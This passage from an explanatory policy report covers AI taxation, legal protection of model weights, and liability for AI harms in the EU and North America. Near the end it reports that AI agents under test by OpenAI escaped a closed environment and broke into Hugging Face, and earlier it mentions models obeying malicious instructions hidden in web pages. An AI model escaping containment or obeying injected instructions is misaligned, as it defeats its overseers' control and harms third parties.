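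*The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), a report by Sanders's minority staff on the Senate HELP Committee, had already proposed a robot tax. Under its summary of recommendations, the tax would apply to "large corporations" and the revenue would be spent on workers harmed by AI, but the summary gives no rate and doesn't define a robot. The staff asked ChatGPT which tasks machines could do, and from its answers estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million US jobs in ten years. They acknowledged the method's limits, and the estimate is poor evidence for how large a tax should be.

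In the same month, Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) listed nine groups of policy ideas without endorsing them. In one, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood suggest studying taxes on tokens sold to people while people are still the main consumers, and taxes on computing hardware if AI systems come to use much of the economy's output. Others included a value-added tax, a low-rate wealth tax on businesses and immediate deductions for all job-related training. Anthropic's later framework reserves new kinds of tax for unprecedented unemployment, according to Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*.

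South Korea went modestly further than any of these proposals. In 2017 its government moved to cut a tax credit for companies investing in automation equipment. The credit had been worth 3 to 7 per cent of the investment, and the cut was up to two percentage points. The measure, which newspapers called the first robot tax, only reduced a subsidy, so officials could use the existing definition of qualifying equipment.

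Ending the immediate write-off for data centres would work in a similar way. At an 8 per cent discount rate, returning to the ordinary depreciation schedule would cost a US company about $2.6 million for every $100 million spent on chips. Salinas's electricity tax would have a smaller effect. One cent is roughly an eighth of what US industrial users pay for a kilowatt-hour, so the tax would add less than 1 per cent to the cost of developing a model, based on Cottier and colleagues' estimate of energy's share of that cost.

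A Brookings analysis compares taxing computing power to taxing steel during the industrial revolution, because both taxes make useful investment more expensive. Judging whether such a tax is worth that added cost requires economic models of taxation.

### What counts as one worker

A payroll tax is easy to apply because each employee is one person with a name and a wage. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) quotes Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the think tank American Action Forum, asking "What counts as one robot?" A company can choose how many AI agents to use for a job. It can have one agent handle a thousand claims in turn or run a thousand copies that handle one each, with much the same token use and cost. A tax per agent would therefore encourage companies to run fewer agents for longer.

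Counting tokens works better, but developers decide how their models divide text into tokens, so a developer could halve a fixed per-token tax by making each token twice as long. Casar's bill avoids this by taxing the tokens' market value. That value is easy to determine when a company sells tokens at a public price. It is harder when an agent is one feature of a software subscription, because the seller has to decide how much of the price is for AI.

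A tax on AI revenue could also fall twice on the same work if Quillmere sells tokens to a software company that then sells an agent to the insurer. A value-added tax avoids this by letting each company reclaim the tax its suppliers charged.

### Moving chips and running open weights

Taxes on data centres, electricity or computing hardware apply where the chips are. If the United States imposed such a tax, Quillmere could serve the insurer from Canada, and the agent would do the same work. Leddy reports that the Tax Foundation, a US think tank, made this objection to the Warner and Wyden proposals. A tax on sales to US customers would be harder to avoid by moving chips, although the government would have to collect it from foreign sellers.

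Open weights are a bigger problem for a sales tax, because the insurer buys no tokens if it downloads a model such as K3 and runs it on its own chips. Casar's bill would charge the company that deploys an open-weight model, but only if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. An insurer that dismisses 100 clerks and installs agents the next day clearly meets that condition. An insurer that doesn't replace clerks who leave could argue that it doesn't meet the condition, and a new insurer that has never employed clerks has no workforce costs to reduce. Two companies doing the same work with the same agents could therefore owe different amounts.

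The tax would also be small. Suppose the insurer's agents take in a billion tokens a year and produce 200 million. At the prices most hosts charged for K3 on its release, those tokens are worth $6,000, and a 2 per cent tax on them is $120. The tax office would have to rely on the insurer's logs for the number of tokens. With wages, it can compare the employer's report with the employee's tax return, and employees have a reason to check that report because their pensions depend on it.

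## Whether copyright, trade secret or property law protects weights

Quillmere can record its weights as an asset, or deduct their cost, without having a legal right to stop other people from using them. The accounting rules require control, which a developer can have by keeping the file on a locked server. It needs a legal right when the file gets out, or when it publishes the file with conditions on its use. Trade secret law gives it a good claim against someone who takes secret weights. Copyright, patents and ordinary property law probably give it little protection, so published weights are the most exposed.

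### Copyright in the numbers

Copyright stops people from copying original expression, such as the text of a novel or a computer program. In most countries the expression must come from a human author, and copyright does not extend to ideas, methods or functions. It is hard to show that weights have a human author, or that they are expression rather than a method or function.

The leading US ruling on authorship, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, concerns an image produced by an AI system. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register copyright in the image and listed his system as the author. The Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the refusal because the Copyright Act requires a human author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later, according to *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026).

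The ruling does not settle whether copyright protects weights. Thaler argued that he was the author himself because he had built and used the machine, but he raised this too late for the court to consider it. A developer would make that argument from the start, naming as authors the engineers who chose the data, the model's design and the training settings. But those engineers did not choose the value of any weight. On a similar question, the Copyright Office takes the view that people who only write prompts do not control an AI system's output enough to be its authors, as Nolan (2025) explains in *Developing An IP Strategy For Protecting AI Assets And Outputs*. An engineer who starts a training run can predict the resulting weights even less well than a prompt writer can predict an output. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide by the law firm Sidley Austin, considers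 copyright in weights unlikely for this reason and notes that no US decision has squarely established it.

British law makes authorship easier to establish. If a computer generates a work without a human author, the law treats the person who made the arrangements necessary to create it as the author, and that could be Quillmere. The weights would still have to count as an original literary work. In 2024 the government consulted on abolishing the rule on computer-generated works.

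The second requirement, expression rather than function, may be the harder one to meet. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* cites a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice that a component is not original if its technical function dictates its form, and argues that each weight is an instruction that can only take the form of a number. This slightly overstates the role of function, since two training runs that start from different random numbers can produce equally good models with quite different weights. But those differences come from chance, and copyright requires creative choice.

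Defenders of copyright in weights can reply that copyright covers compiled software, which is also a string of numbers that people cannot read. But compiled software is a translation of source code that a programmer wrote, and weights have no such source text. Copyright in the code that runs the model doesn't protect the weights much either, because a rival can load them with its own program.

### Copies of other people's works inside the weights

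Copyright can also work against a developer. If the weights contain copies of songs or photographs from the training data, the owners of those works may be able to stop the developer from distributing the file, or even keeping it. In November 2025, courts in London and Munich reached opposite conclusions on whether weights contain such copies.

In the Munich case, GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over nine songs after finding that ChatGPT would reproduce song lyrics, exactly or with small changes. The court compared the lyrics with the model's answers to simple prompts, such as a request for the chorus of a named song (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*). The judges concluded from the match that the model had memorised the lyrics, and they held that a memorised work is a reproduction fixed in the model. Verfassungsblog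 (2025) explains that lyrics only "reflected" in the weights still count as a copy, because a copy in German law need only make the work perceptible indirectly.

OpenAI relied on the EU's exception for text and data mining, which permits copying for automated analysis. The court accepted that the exception covers copying to assemble training data but held that it does not cover the copies left in the model. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in the model and in its answers, to disclose related revenue and to pay damages. OpenAI has appealed.

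Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion, in London. Getty withdrew its claim about training during the trial because, as Tobitt (2025) reports, it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It still claimed that Stability had imported an "infringing copy", namely the model. According to Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the judge, Joanna Smith, held that offering the weights for download in Britain, where people did download them, amounted to importation. But she found that the weights do not store Getty's photographs and, in a passage quoted by IRIS Merlin, "are not themselves an infringing copy".

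Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because Stability had copied Getty's photographs while making it. Smith rejected this but gave Getty permission to appeal. CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* reports that she called the issue a "pure question of law". The Court of Appeal listed the case for 10 November 2026.

The two rulings are easier to reconcile on the facts than on the law. A model can memorise a famous song that appears thousands of times in its training data and retain only general patterns from most other material. The K2-Horizon weights take up about a twenty-eighth of the space of the training data the team released, so they could hardly contain all of it word for word. Suno, which runs a music generator, made a similar argument about capacity when GEMA sued it over six songs. According to Conventus Law, the Munich court replied in July 2026 that GEMA's claim covered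 only those six. The court also held that an exact copy is unnecessary if the model has taken over part of a work's content. That ruling is not final either.

Frosio (2025) argues in *Copyright in Formaldehyde* that the Munich court misread how machine learning works and mislabelled memorisation as reproduction. But the court seems right that if a model recites a whole chorus when given only the title, and isn't searching the web, the information must be in the weights. Whether the law should call that a copy is partly a matter of policy. Cooper and Grimmelmann, in work discussed in MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI*, say it should, while Larroyed rejects memorisation as a legal concept.

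The EU's Court of Justice may not resolve this soon. In the first generative AI case to reach it, a Hungarian publisher sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (November 2026) advised the court that the questions about training were hypothetical, since nothing showed that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles. The court does not have to follow this advice.

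Developers have a lot at stake because they can't easily delete a song from a set of weights. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case* (2026) reports that the order requires Suno to stop storing the songs as parameters in the model and to stop offering that model in Germany. A filter that blocks infringing output would not satisfy the first part, so Suno would have to retrain the model or find some way to remove the songs from its weights. In Britain, developers that release open weights have more to lose than those that sell hosted access. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that even if Getty won its appeal, Stability would import nothing by selling access to a model on servers abroad. A ruling for Getty could therefore push developers towards hosted access.

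If the German view prevails, weights can be a copy of someone else's song even if copyright does not protect the weights themselves. If a thief offered Quillmere's model for download in Germany, songwriters might have a copyright claim against the thief while Quillmere had none.

### The database right and patents

The EU gives database makers a separate right that lasts 15 years and does not require creativity. It lets them stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of the contents. Only makers based in the EU qualify, so Mistral might have this right but Quillmere could not.

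EU law defines a database as a collection of independent items that a person can look up individually. Each number in a weights file can be looked up individually, but unlike a phone number in a directory, it means nothing without the others. Dreyfus, a French law firm, concludes that the database right generally does not cover trained models. Wolters Kluwer is more hopeful, because the Court of Justice has accepted that a topographical map can be a database if a third party finds value in the items extracted from it.

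The maker must also have invested in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents. In *BHB v William Hill* (2004), the organisers of British horse racing tried to stop a bookmaker from using lists of races and runners from their database, which cost them about £4 million a year. The Court of Justice held that money spent on creating the contents does not count. The organisers had decided which horses would run in which races, so they had created the information rather than collected it.

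Training seems to create weights in the same sense. Wolters Kluwer suggests two ways around this: the weights may be a structured presentation of information in the training data, or they may be numbers that already existed. The second argument would also have protected the racing lists, since the names of the horses and the dates existed before anyone combined them. The first is more plausible, but it requires "presentation" to include a file that nobody can read. A developer's collection of training data is a much better candidate for the right than the weights.

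Patents protect inventions for about 20 years, even against people who arrive at the same invention independently. To be patentable, an invention must fall into certain categories, such as processes and machines, and a list of numbers does not. Chambers cites *Digitech v Electronics for Imaging*, a US ruling that bare data is outside those categories. A developer can patent a better way to train or run a model if it improves the technology itself, but applying ordinary machine learning to a new field is not enough. Europe similarly requires the invention to have a technical effect beyond the calculation.

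A patent on a training method gives only indirect control over weights. US law forbids importing products made abroad by a patented process, but in *Bayer v Housey* (2003) a federal appeals court limited that rule to physical goods. A rival could therefore use the method to train weights in another country and bring them into the US. The patent holder may never find out, because it normally can't tell from the weights how they were trained. To get the patent, it must also publish the method, which might be the part of the work it most wants to keep secret.

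### Trade secrets

US law protects information as a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Secret weights easily fit this definition, even if no human wrote them. Nolan notes that ownership depends on lawful possession, not on who created the information.

Reasonable steps need not be perfect. Chambers lists tiered access, encryption, monitoring for unauthorised extraction, staff training and confidentiality agreements. If Quillmere keeps its 800-gigabyte file encrypted, lets only a few engineers copy it and logs each transfer, it should meet the standard. If it sends the file to potential customers without a confidentiality agreement, it may lose protection even if nobody misuses the copy. Developers therefore have a legal reason to pay for security as well as a commercial one.

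Weights also avoid a common problem in trade secret cases, where judges expect the owner to define the secret precisely. Nolan warns that terms like "algorithm" or "model" may be too vague, but Quillmere can identify an exact file. If an engineer takes the file and trains the model a little further at a new company, the weights will change but should remain much closer to Quillmere's than those of any independently trained model.

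Trade secret law still leaves gaps. A rival can legally train an equally good model, or take apart a product it bought honestly to learn how it works. Someone who receives a stolen copy is liable only if they know, or have reason to know, that it was stolen. If the weights spread widely enough to become generally known, they lose trade secret protection. Quillmere could still sue the person who leaked them, but that person is unlikely to be able to pay $100 million.

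A Beijing court has protected a model's structure and parameters outside trade secret law. Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, had a filter that turned video of a person into a comic-style drawing. It sued Yiruike, whose rival app offered a very similar filter, and showed that the models behind the two filters had nearly the same structure and parameters. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court gave final judgment for Douyin in 2025. It applied the general clause of China's law against unfair competition, treating the model's structure and parameters as a commercial interest that Douyin had built through its own investment.

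The ruling protects the weights themselves without treating them as a copyright work. It is unclear how widely it applies, because whether a general ban on unfair competition applies depends heavily on how close the copying was, and the ban may not cover someone who isn't a competitor. The parameters also matched so closely that the facts were unusually simple. American courts have less room to rule this way because federal copyright law overrides many state rules against copying.

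### Property in a file

Ordinary property rights would solve the problem of the innocent recipient, because they hold against everyone. An owner can usually recover a stolen painting even from a buyer who didn't know it was stolen.

English law traditionally sorted personal property into things that people can physically possess, such as paintings, and rights that they can enforce only by legal action, such as debts. Crypto-tokens like bitcoin fit neither category. Under the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, a thing, including a digital thing, can now be the object of property rights even though it belongs to neither category. The Act does not list which things qualify, so judges have to decide.

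The Law Commission, the official body whose work led to the Act, placed great importance on whether a thing is rivalrous, meaning that one person's use or control of it necessarily interferes with another's. If Alice sends Bob a bitcoin, she no longer has it, but she can send him a copy of a model's weights and keep her own. A court that follows the Law Commission would therefore probably leave weights outside the new category, along with other information that people can copy freely.

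Earlier English cases also declined to apply property rules to information. In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), a student who read an exam paper in advance had not stolen the information in it, because confidential information was not property that could be stolen. In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), the Court of Appeal refused to let a database manager keep a customer's electronic database until the customer paid, although a garage can keep a car until the repair bill is paid.

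A leak destroys much of the value of secret weights, but this doesn't make them rivalrous, because the developer loses exclusivity, which trade secret law already deals with. Developers also need property rights less than holders of bitcoin do. When a company that stores bitcoin goes bankrupt, its customers need property rights to get their coins ahead of its creditors, whereas Quillmere could use its backup copy of the weights if its cloud company went bankrupt.

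### Whether open-weight licences bind strangers

A licence is permission to do something that the law would otherwise forbid. Copyright makes open-source software licences effective because anyone who copies the program without following the licence infringes copyright, whether or not they agreed to its terms. If copyright does not cover weights, anyone who has the file may copy it without permission, and the licence can work only as a contract.

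Suppose a start-up downloads Moonshot's K3 model, accepts the licence and posts a copy on a file-sharing network. A large hosting company downloads that copy and sells access to the model without signing the separate agreement that Moonshot requires of big hosts. Moonshot may have a claim against the start-up for breach of contract, if the licence forbids passing on the weights without its terms. It has no such claim against the hosting company, which never agreed to the licence. Moonshot cannot rely on trade secret law either, because it published the weights.

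Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley, in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), argue that even the contract claim is doubtful. Weights and outputs are mostly not copyrightable, so there may be nothing to license. US copyright law also overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright, and some courts have extended this to contracts. In 2022, for example, a federal appeals court rejected the lyrics site Genius's claim that Google had breached its terms of use by copying lyrics. Henderson and Lemley expect terms that forbid competition to be the hardest to enforce, and note that no developer had yet sought damages or a court order to enforce such terms. They want legislation rather than private licences to separate good uses of AI from bad ones.

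There is a strong argument, however, that a contract still binds the parties who agreed to it. In *ProCD v Zeidenberg* (1996), a company sold telephone listings on a disc under a licence that forbade commercial use, and a buyer put the listings on the internet. Another federal appeals court assumed that the listings themselves could not be copyrighted but enforced the licence, reasoning that a contract affects only those who agree to it, while copyright affects everyone. On that reasoning, the licence would not bind strangers, and the judge remarked that someone who found the disc in the street would not be bound.

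Developers could also argue that a hosting company that reads the licence and uses the weights anyway has accepted it by conduct. US courts have held companies to terms on this basis when they repeatedly took data from someone else's servers, knowing the conditions. The argument is weaker if the host took nothing from Moonshot's servers, because Moonshot then gave the host nothing in return for its supposed promise. A host might also be liable for persuading a licensee to break its contract. In the EU, the database right would bind people who never agreed to the licence if it covered weights, which Wolters Kluwer sees as one of its attractions, but the right generally protects only EU makers, and K3's developer is Chinese.

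In practice, the uncertainty protects developers to some extent. A large cloud company would rather pay for an agreement than risk being the defendant in the first case where a court finds copyright in weights. A licence will have much less effect on a small host, or on someone who wants to use a model for something its licence forbids. NTIA points out that data centres can receive legal demands, but this only partly solves the problem, since a demand needs a legal right behind it.

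### Learning from a model's answers

A rival can acquire many of a model's abilities without access to its weights through distillation, which means training its own model on the other model's outputs. Suppose a competitor opens a paid account with Quillmere, sends 10 million questions of 100 tokens each and gets 500-token answers. At K3's launch prices, this would cost $78,000. The competitor would still have to pay for training, but the $78,000 would buy it some of the benefit of a $100 million training run.

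It is hard to call this theft. Quillmere still has its weights, and the competitor never had them and paid for every answer. The answers usually have no human author, so copying them usually does not infringe copyright. The competitor's model has different weights and perhaps a different design, so Quillmere would lack the evidence that won Douyin's case.

Trade secret law permits reverse engineering, working out how a product functions by examining it. The nearest US case against this reading is *Compulife v Newman*, in which a company's agent used a program to collect millions of life-insurance quotes from a public website. Anyone could request a quote, but the courts found that taking so many was an improper way to get the underlying database. Nolan suggests that mass querying of an AI model could be improper for the same reason. But even 10 million answers don't add up to a model's weights,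 in the way that enough quotes add up to a large part of the secret database. Quillmere would have to argue that the secret is the model's behaviour, which it sells to anyone who opens an account.

That leaves the terms of service, which often forbid customers to train competing models. The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* observes that these terms have come to control replication almost by accident. A dispute between two software companies shows how much such terms can matter. World Programming bought licences for a program made by SAS Institute, studied how it behaved and wrote a competing one. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice held that copyright did not protect the program's functions and that a lawful user could observe and test it, whatever the licence said. In the United States, SAS sued over the same conduct for breach of contract and fraud, and won about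 $79 million.

The European rule that overrode SAS's licence applies only to computer programs, so it protects people who distil a model only if the model counts as a computer program. Under the EU's general trade secrets law, by contrast, a contract can validly limit a customer's right to study a product.

Like open-weight licences, terms of service bind only those who agree to them. If a data broker collects the answers and sells them to the competitor, the broker has broken its promise to Quillmere, but the competitor never made one. The competitor's liability can also depend on how it gets access. Using stolen passwords is a crime in most countries, and opening accounts under false names may be fraud. Using an account opened honestly for a forbidden purpose probably isn't computer crime in the United States, because the Supreme Court held in 2021 that misusing access one is entitled to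 does not break the main federal hacking law.

### A new right for weights

Some lawyers want legislators to create a dedicated right for AI models, although Dreyfus says no specific reform is planned. One precedent is the ten-year right in computer chip layouts that Congress created in 1984. Layouts were expensive to design, cheap to copy and fitted poorly into copyright and patent law. The right allowed competitors to study a layout and design their own. A similar right for weights might last three years and forbid copying the file, even after slight retraining, while allowing distillation and independent training. The table shows what such a right would change for Quillmere.

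| What happens | Quillmere's position under US law now | With a narrow right against copying |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer takes the secret file to a rival | Good trade secret and contract claims | The same, plus a copying claim |
| A stranger runs a leaked copy without knowing its origin | Probably no claim | A copying claim |
| Quillmere publishes the weights, and a host that never accepted the licence sells access | Probably no claim | A copying claim |
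| A customer distils the model, against the terms of service | A contract claim of uncertain strength | No change |
| A rival trains an equally good model | No claim | No change |

The best argument for the right is that it would help developers that publish their weights. The law now favours secrecy, since a developer that keeps its weights hidden has a trade secret, while one that releases them may have no legal protection. With an enforceable right, a developer could publish its weights for researchers and small firms and still charge large companies that host the model. Conditions against dangerous uses would also bind people who got the file second-hand.

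However, developers are already spending heavily without such a right. Anthropic's compute bill was $8.9 billion for half a year, and there is little sign in this that fear of copying is holding it back. Europe's experience with the database right is also discouraging. The European Commission reviewed the right in 2005 and could not show that it had increased the production of databases. A leading directory listed 3,095 European databases in 2004, almost the same number as in 1998, when the right took effect in most countries.

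A new right would also be awkward to apply. People routinely retrain published weights and merge several sets into one, as the K2-Horizon team did with its five specialist versions. If different companies had made those versions, anyone merging them might need permission from each company, and there is no settled way to measure how much of one model survives in another. Songwriters and photographers could reasonably ask why a developer should get an exclusive right in weights trained on their work while it denies owing them anything.

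The narrow version would avoid the worst of these problems, since it would leave rivals free to learn from each other's models. But it would mainly benefit companies that choose to publish their weights, and they have kept publishing without it. The case for it would be much stronger if developers such as Moonshot began withholding their weights because large hosts were ignoring their licences.

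## Who is liable when an AI system causes harm

When an AI system harms someone, the victim has to sue a person or a company, because the system is not a legal person and has no assets. Lawyers can treat the system as a product, a service or an agent, and the choice determines whom the victim sues and what they must prove. From 9 December 2026 the European Union treats AI systems as products, though only for certain kinds of harm. Judges in North America are still deciding the question case by case.

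### Product, service or agent

Under strict liability, the maker of a product pays for harm that a defect causes, even if it took every reasonable care. If a kettle's faulty wiring burns someone, they have to show that the kettle was unsafe and that it burned them, but not who at the factory made a mistake. The usual justification is that the maker knows most about the risk and can spread the cost of accidents over all its sales. Many US courts soften the rule for design defects by asking whether a reasonable safer design was available, which comes close to asking whether the maker was careless.

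The provider of a service is liable only if it was at fault, which usually means that it failed to take reasonable care. A patient has no claim just because an operation went badly. Courts often treat information the same way. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms ate a poisonous kind and needed liver transplants. A US federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, so the publisher was not strictly liable. It added that the result might be different for software that fails to do its job.

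If an AI system is an agent, whoever it acts for is liable, as an employer is under vicarious liability. The employer can be liable without having been careless, but normally only if the employee was. If a delivery driver hits a child whom no careful driver could have avoided, neither the driver nor the employer is liable. In 2006 the American Law Institute, whose Restatements summarise US case law, took the view that a computer program is a tool of its user and cannot be an agent in this sense, so calling software an agent is an analogy.

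The labels matter less where a contract settles the question. Suppose the insurer's Quillmere agent wrongly rejects a homeowner's claim for $10,000. Product law would not help her, because it generally doesn't cover purely financial losses. But her policy obliges the insurer to pay valid claims, so the insurer owes her the $10,000 however the law classifies the agent. The labels matter more when the victim has no such contract, or when the insurer wants to recover the money from Quillmere and their contract doesn't settle who bears the loss.

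### The EU's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It covers products that first go on sale or into use in the EU after 8 December 2026, and names software as a product. The explanatory recitals that open the adopted text, the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), apply the rules whether customers install the software or use it over the internet, and class the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Quillmere therefore can't avoid the directive by selling only hosted access, although the US Treasury classifies the same access as a service for tax.

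A weights file on its own is a harder case. The recitals exclude information, such as e-books and bare source code, from the meaning of "product". A weights file resembles both, since it is a set of numbers that does nothing until a program loads it. But this argument would probably give a developer little protection. Weights become a component once somebody builds them into a working system, and the maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product.

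The directive lets people, but not companies, claim compensation for certain losses. It covers death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property unless the owner uses it exclusively for work, and loss of data that isn't used for work. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy. This excludes much of the harm that AI agents doing office work are likely to cause, such as wrongly refusing a loan or a job application. A company cannot use a contract to limit its liability to victims for the harms the directive covers.

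A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Under the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour is liable for harm that behaviour causes, so a developer gains little by showing that it did not expect its model's behaviour. But a model is not defective merely because its successor is better.

Under the old rules, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. The directive removes this defence when the defect comes from software under the manufacturer's control, including faulty or missing safety updates. A manufacturer that can still send updates has control. A hosted model therefore stays under its developer's control as long as the developer offers it, while a developer that publishes weights cannot update the copies that others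 have downloaded.

The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is difficult with a system that even its developer can't fully explain. If she presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that what she has to prove is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI system works. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, but a developer without good test records would struggle to do so.

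Developers will probably often use one remaining defence. A company is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under its control. This might excuse a new kind of failure, but it should not excuse inventing facts or obeying malicious instructions hidden in a web page, because researchers have documented both for years.

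### Open weights and modified models

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The recitals describe such software as having a licence that lets anyone run, copy, study, change and share it. A university team that publishes its weights, as the K2-Horizon team did, probably qualifies. Moonshot probably doesn't, because its K3 licence restricts large hosts and the company sells access to the model.

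Giving weights away under a fully open licence to attract customers falls between commercial and non-commercial supply. The recitals treat free products in a sponsoring campaign as commercial. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, a guide for small Austrian businesses, suspects that the business context matters more than the product being free.

The exemption protects the publisher of the weights from product claims by victims, but a company that builds those weights into a product it sells is liable for their defects.

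A company can also become the manufacturer of someone else's product by substantially modifying it outside the original maker's control and then supplying it. If safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial when it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker did not foresee in its risk assessment, and creates or increases a hazard. Fine-tuning a general model to write in a company's house style would be very unlikely to meet this test, but removing the safeguards that stop it from helping with dangerous requests probably would.

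Someone who modifies a product is not liable if they prove that the harm came from a part they did not change. This is practical for a refurbished lorry, where an engineer can tell the new brakes from the old engine. It is harder for a company that fine-tunes a model, because further training usually changes numbers throughout the weights file, leaving no part that is easy to identify as unchanged.

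A model that went on sale in 2025 stays under the 1985 rules unless an update changes it substantially, in which case the new directive's recitals treat it as newly supplied. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's guide, warns that updates could bring existing products under the new law. This is likely to happen quickly to hosted models that developers improve every few months.

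### National laws and the abandoned companion

Member states have to write the directive into their own law, and many are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that by late summer 2026 Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps and five had made no visible progress. Germany has since finished. Its parliament voted on the law on 8 October and the federal gazette published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky, while Austria still had only a ministry draft on 4 December.

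If a country misses the deadline for putting the directive into national law, a victim can't enforce the directive against a company, because EU directives bind governments, not private parties. She would have to rely on the old national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows. She might also be able to sue the government for the delay.

States generally may not be stricter or more lenient than the directive, but they can choose whether to hold companies liable for undiscoverable defects. Finland will continue to do so, which means a developer excused in Germany may still be liable in Finland for the same defect. Finland and Sweden have also drafted looser wording on when proof is too difficult. Reed Smith points out that the directive doesn't expressly allow this, so judges may have to decide whether it is allowed.

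The European Commission proposed a companion law in 2022 for claims based on fault. If a victim showed that a company had broken a relevant duty, such as one under the EU's AI Act, the court could have presumed that the breach led to the AI system's harmful output. This would have helped victims recover some losses that the product rules leave out, such as those from a discriminatory rejection. The Commission dropped the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

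Some politicians want to revive the EU's proposed AI liability rules. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat in the European Parliament, argues for a new attempt. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the parties supporting the Commission's president disagree about it. In the debate, a Green member said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The comparison suits injuries, which the Product Liability Directive now covers, but is less helpful for a wrongly refused loan, where the question is whether the victim should have to prove fault.

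### Three rulings in North America

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversation with a character on Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented personalities. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, refused in May 2025 to dismiss most of Garcia's claims. She held that the app was a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also let claims continue against Google, which had allegedly supplied a component. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle, so no jury considered whether the design was defective. Conway's distinction between design and ideas is difficult to apply to a chatbot, since its training is part of its design and determines what it tells people.

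Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and was rejected every time, once at 1:50 a.m., within an hour of applying. In *Mobley v. Workday*, he sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination. US employment discrimination laws also apply to an employer's agents, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be one because employers had allegedly delegated the screening of applicants to it. In May 2025 she allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. Both rulings concern whether the claims may go forward, and Workday denies that its software discriminates.

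The agent in Mobley's case is the software company, Workday, not its software. Calling the vendor an agent makes it liable in its own right, whereas vicarious liability moves liability from the agent to the employer. A developer that sells a finished hiring agent resembles Workday more closely than does a developer that sells tokens to a company that builds its own.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It wrongly told him he could claim the discount after travelling, and the airline refused to pay. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and awarded him about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and found that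 the airline had not taken reasonable care over its accuracy. Moffatt therefore won on the basis that the chatbot was a service the airline provided, although commentators often cite his case as one about agents.

### State suits and statutes in the United States

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's October article *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI replies that it has built protections suited to users' ages.

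California's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns harm to a company that wasn't using the product. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive and that the company is a public nuisance, meaning that its conduct endangers the community at large. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI's spokesperson objected that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

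Product law would fit this incident badly, because OpenAI was testing the agents and had not sold them. Under the EU directive, a company can defend itself by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service, and Hugging Face could not claim anyway because it is a company. If the agents were employees, OpenAI might argue that they had gone beyond their job. Bonta avoids both difficulties by suing over OpenAI's own conduct. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Whether it was foreseeable will probably be the main dispute if the case reaches trial.

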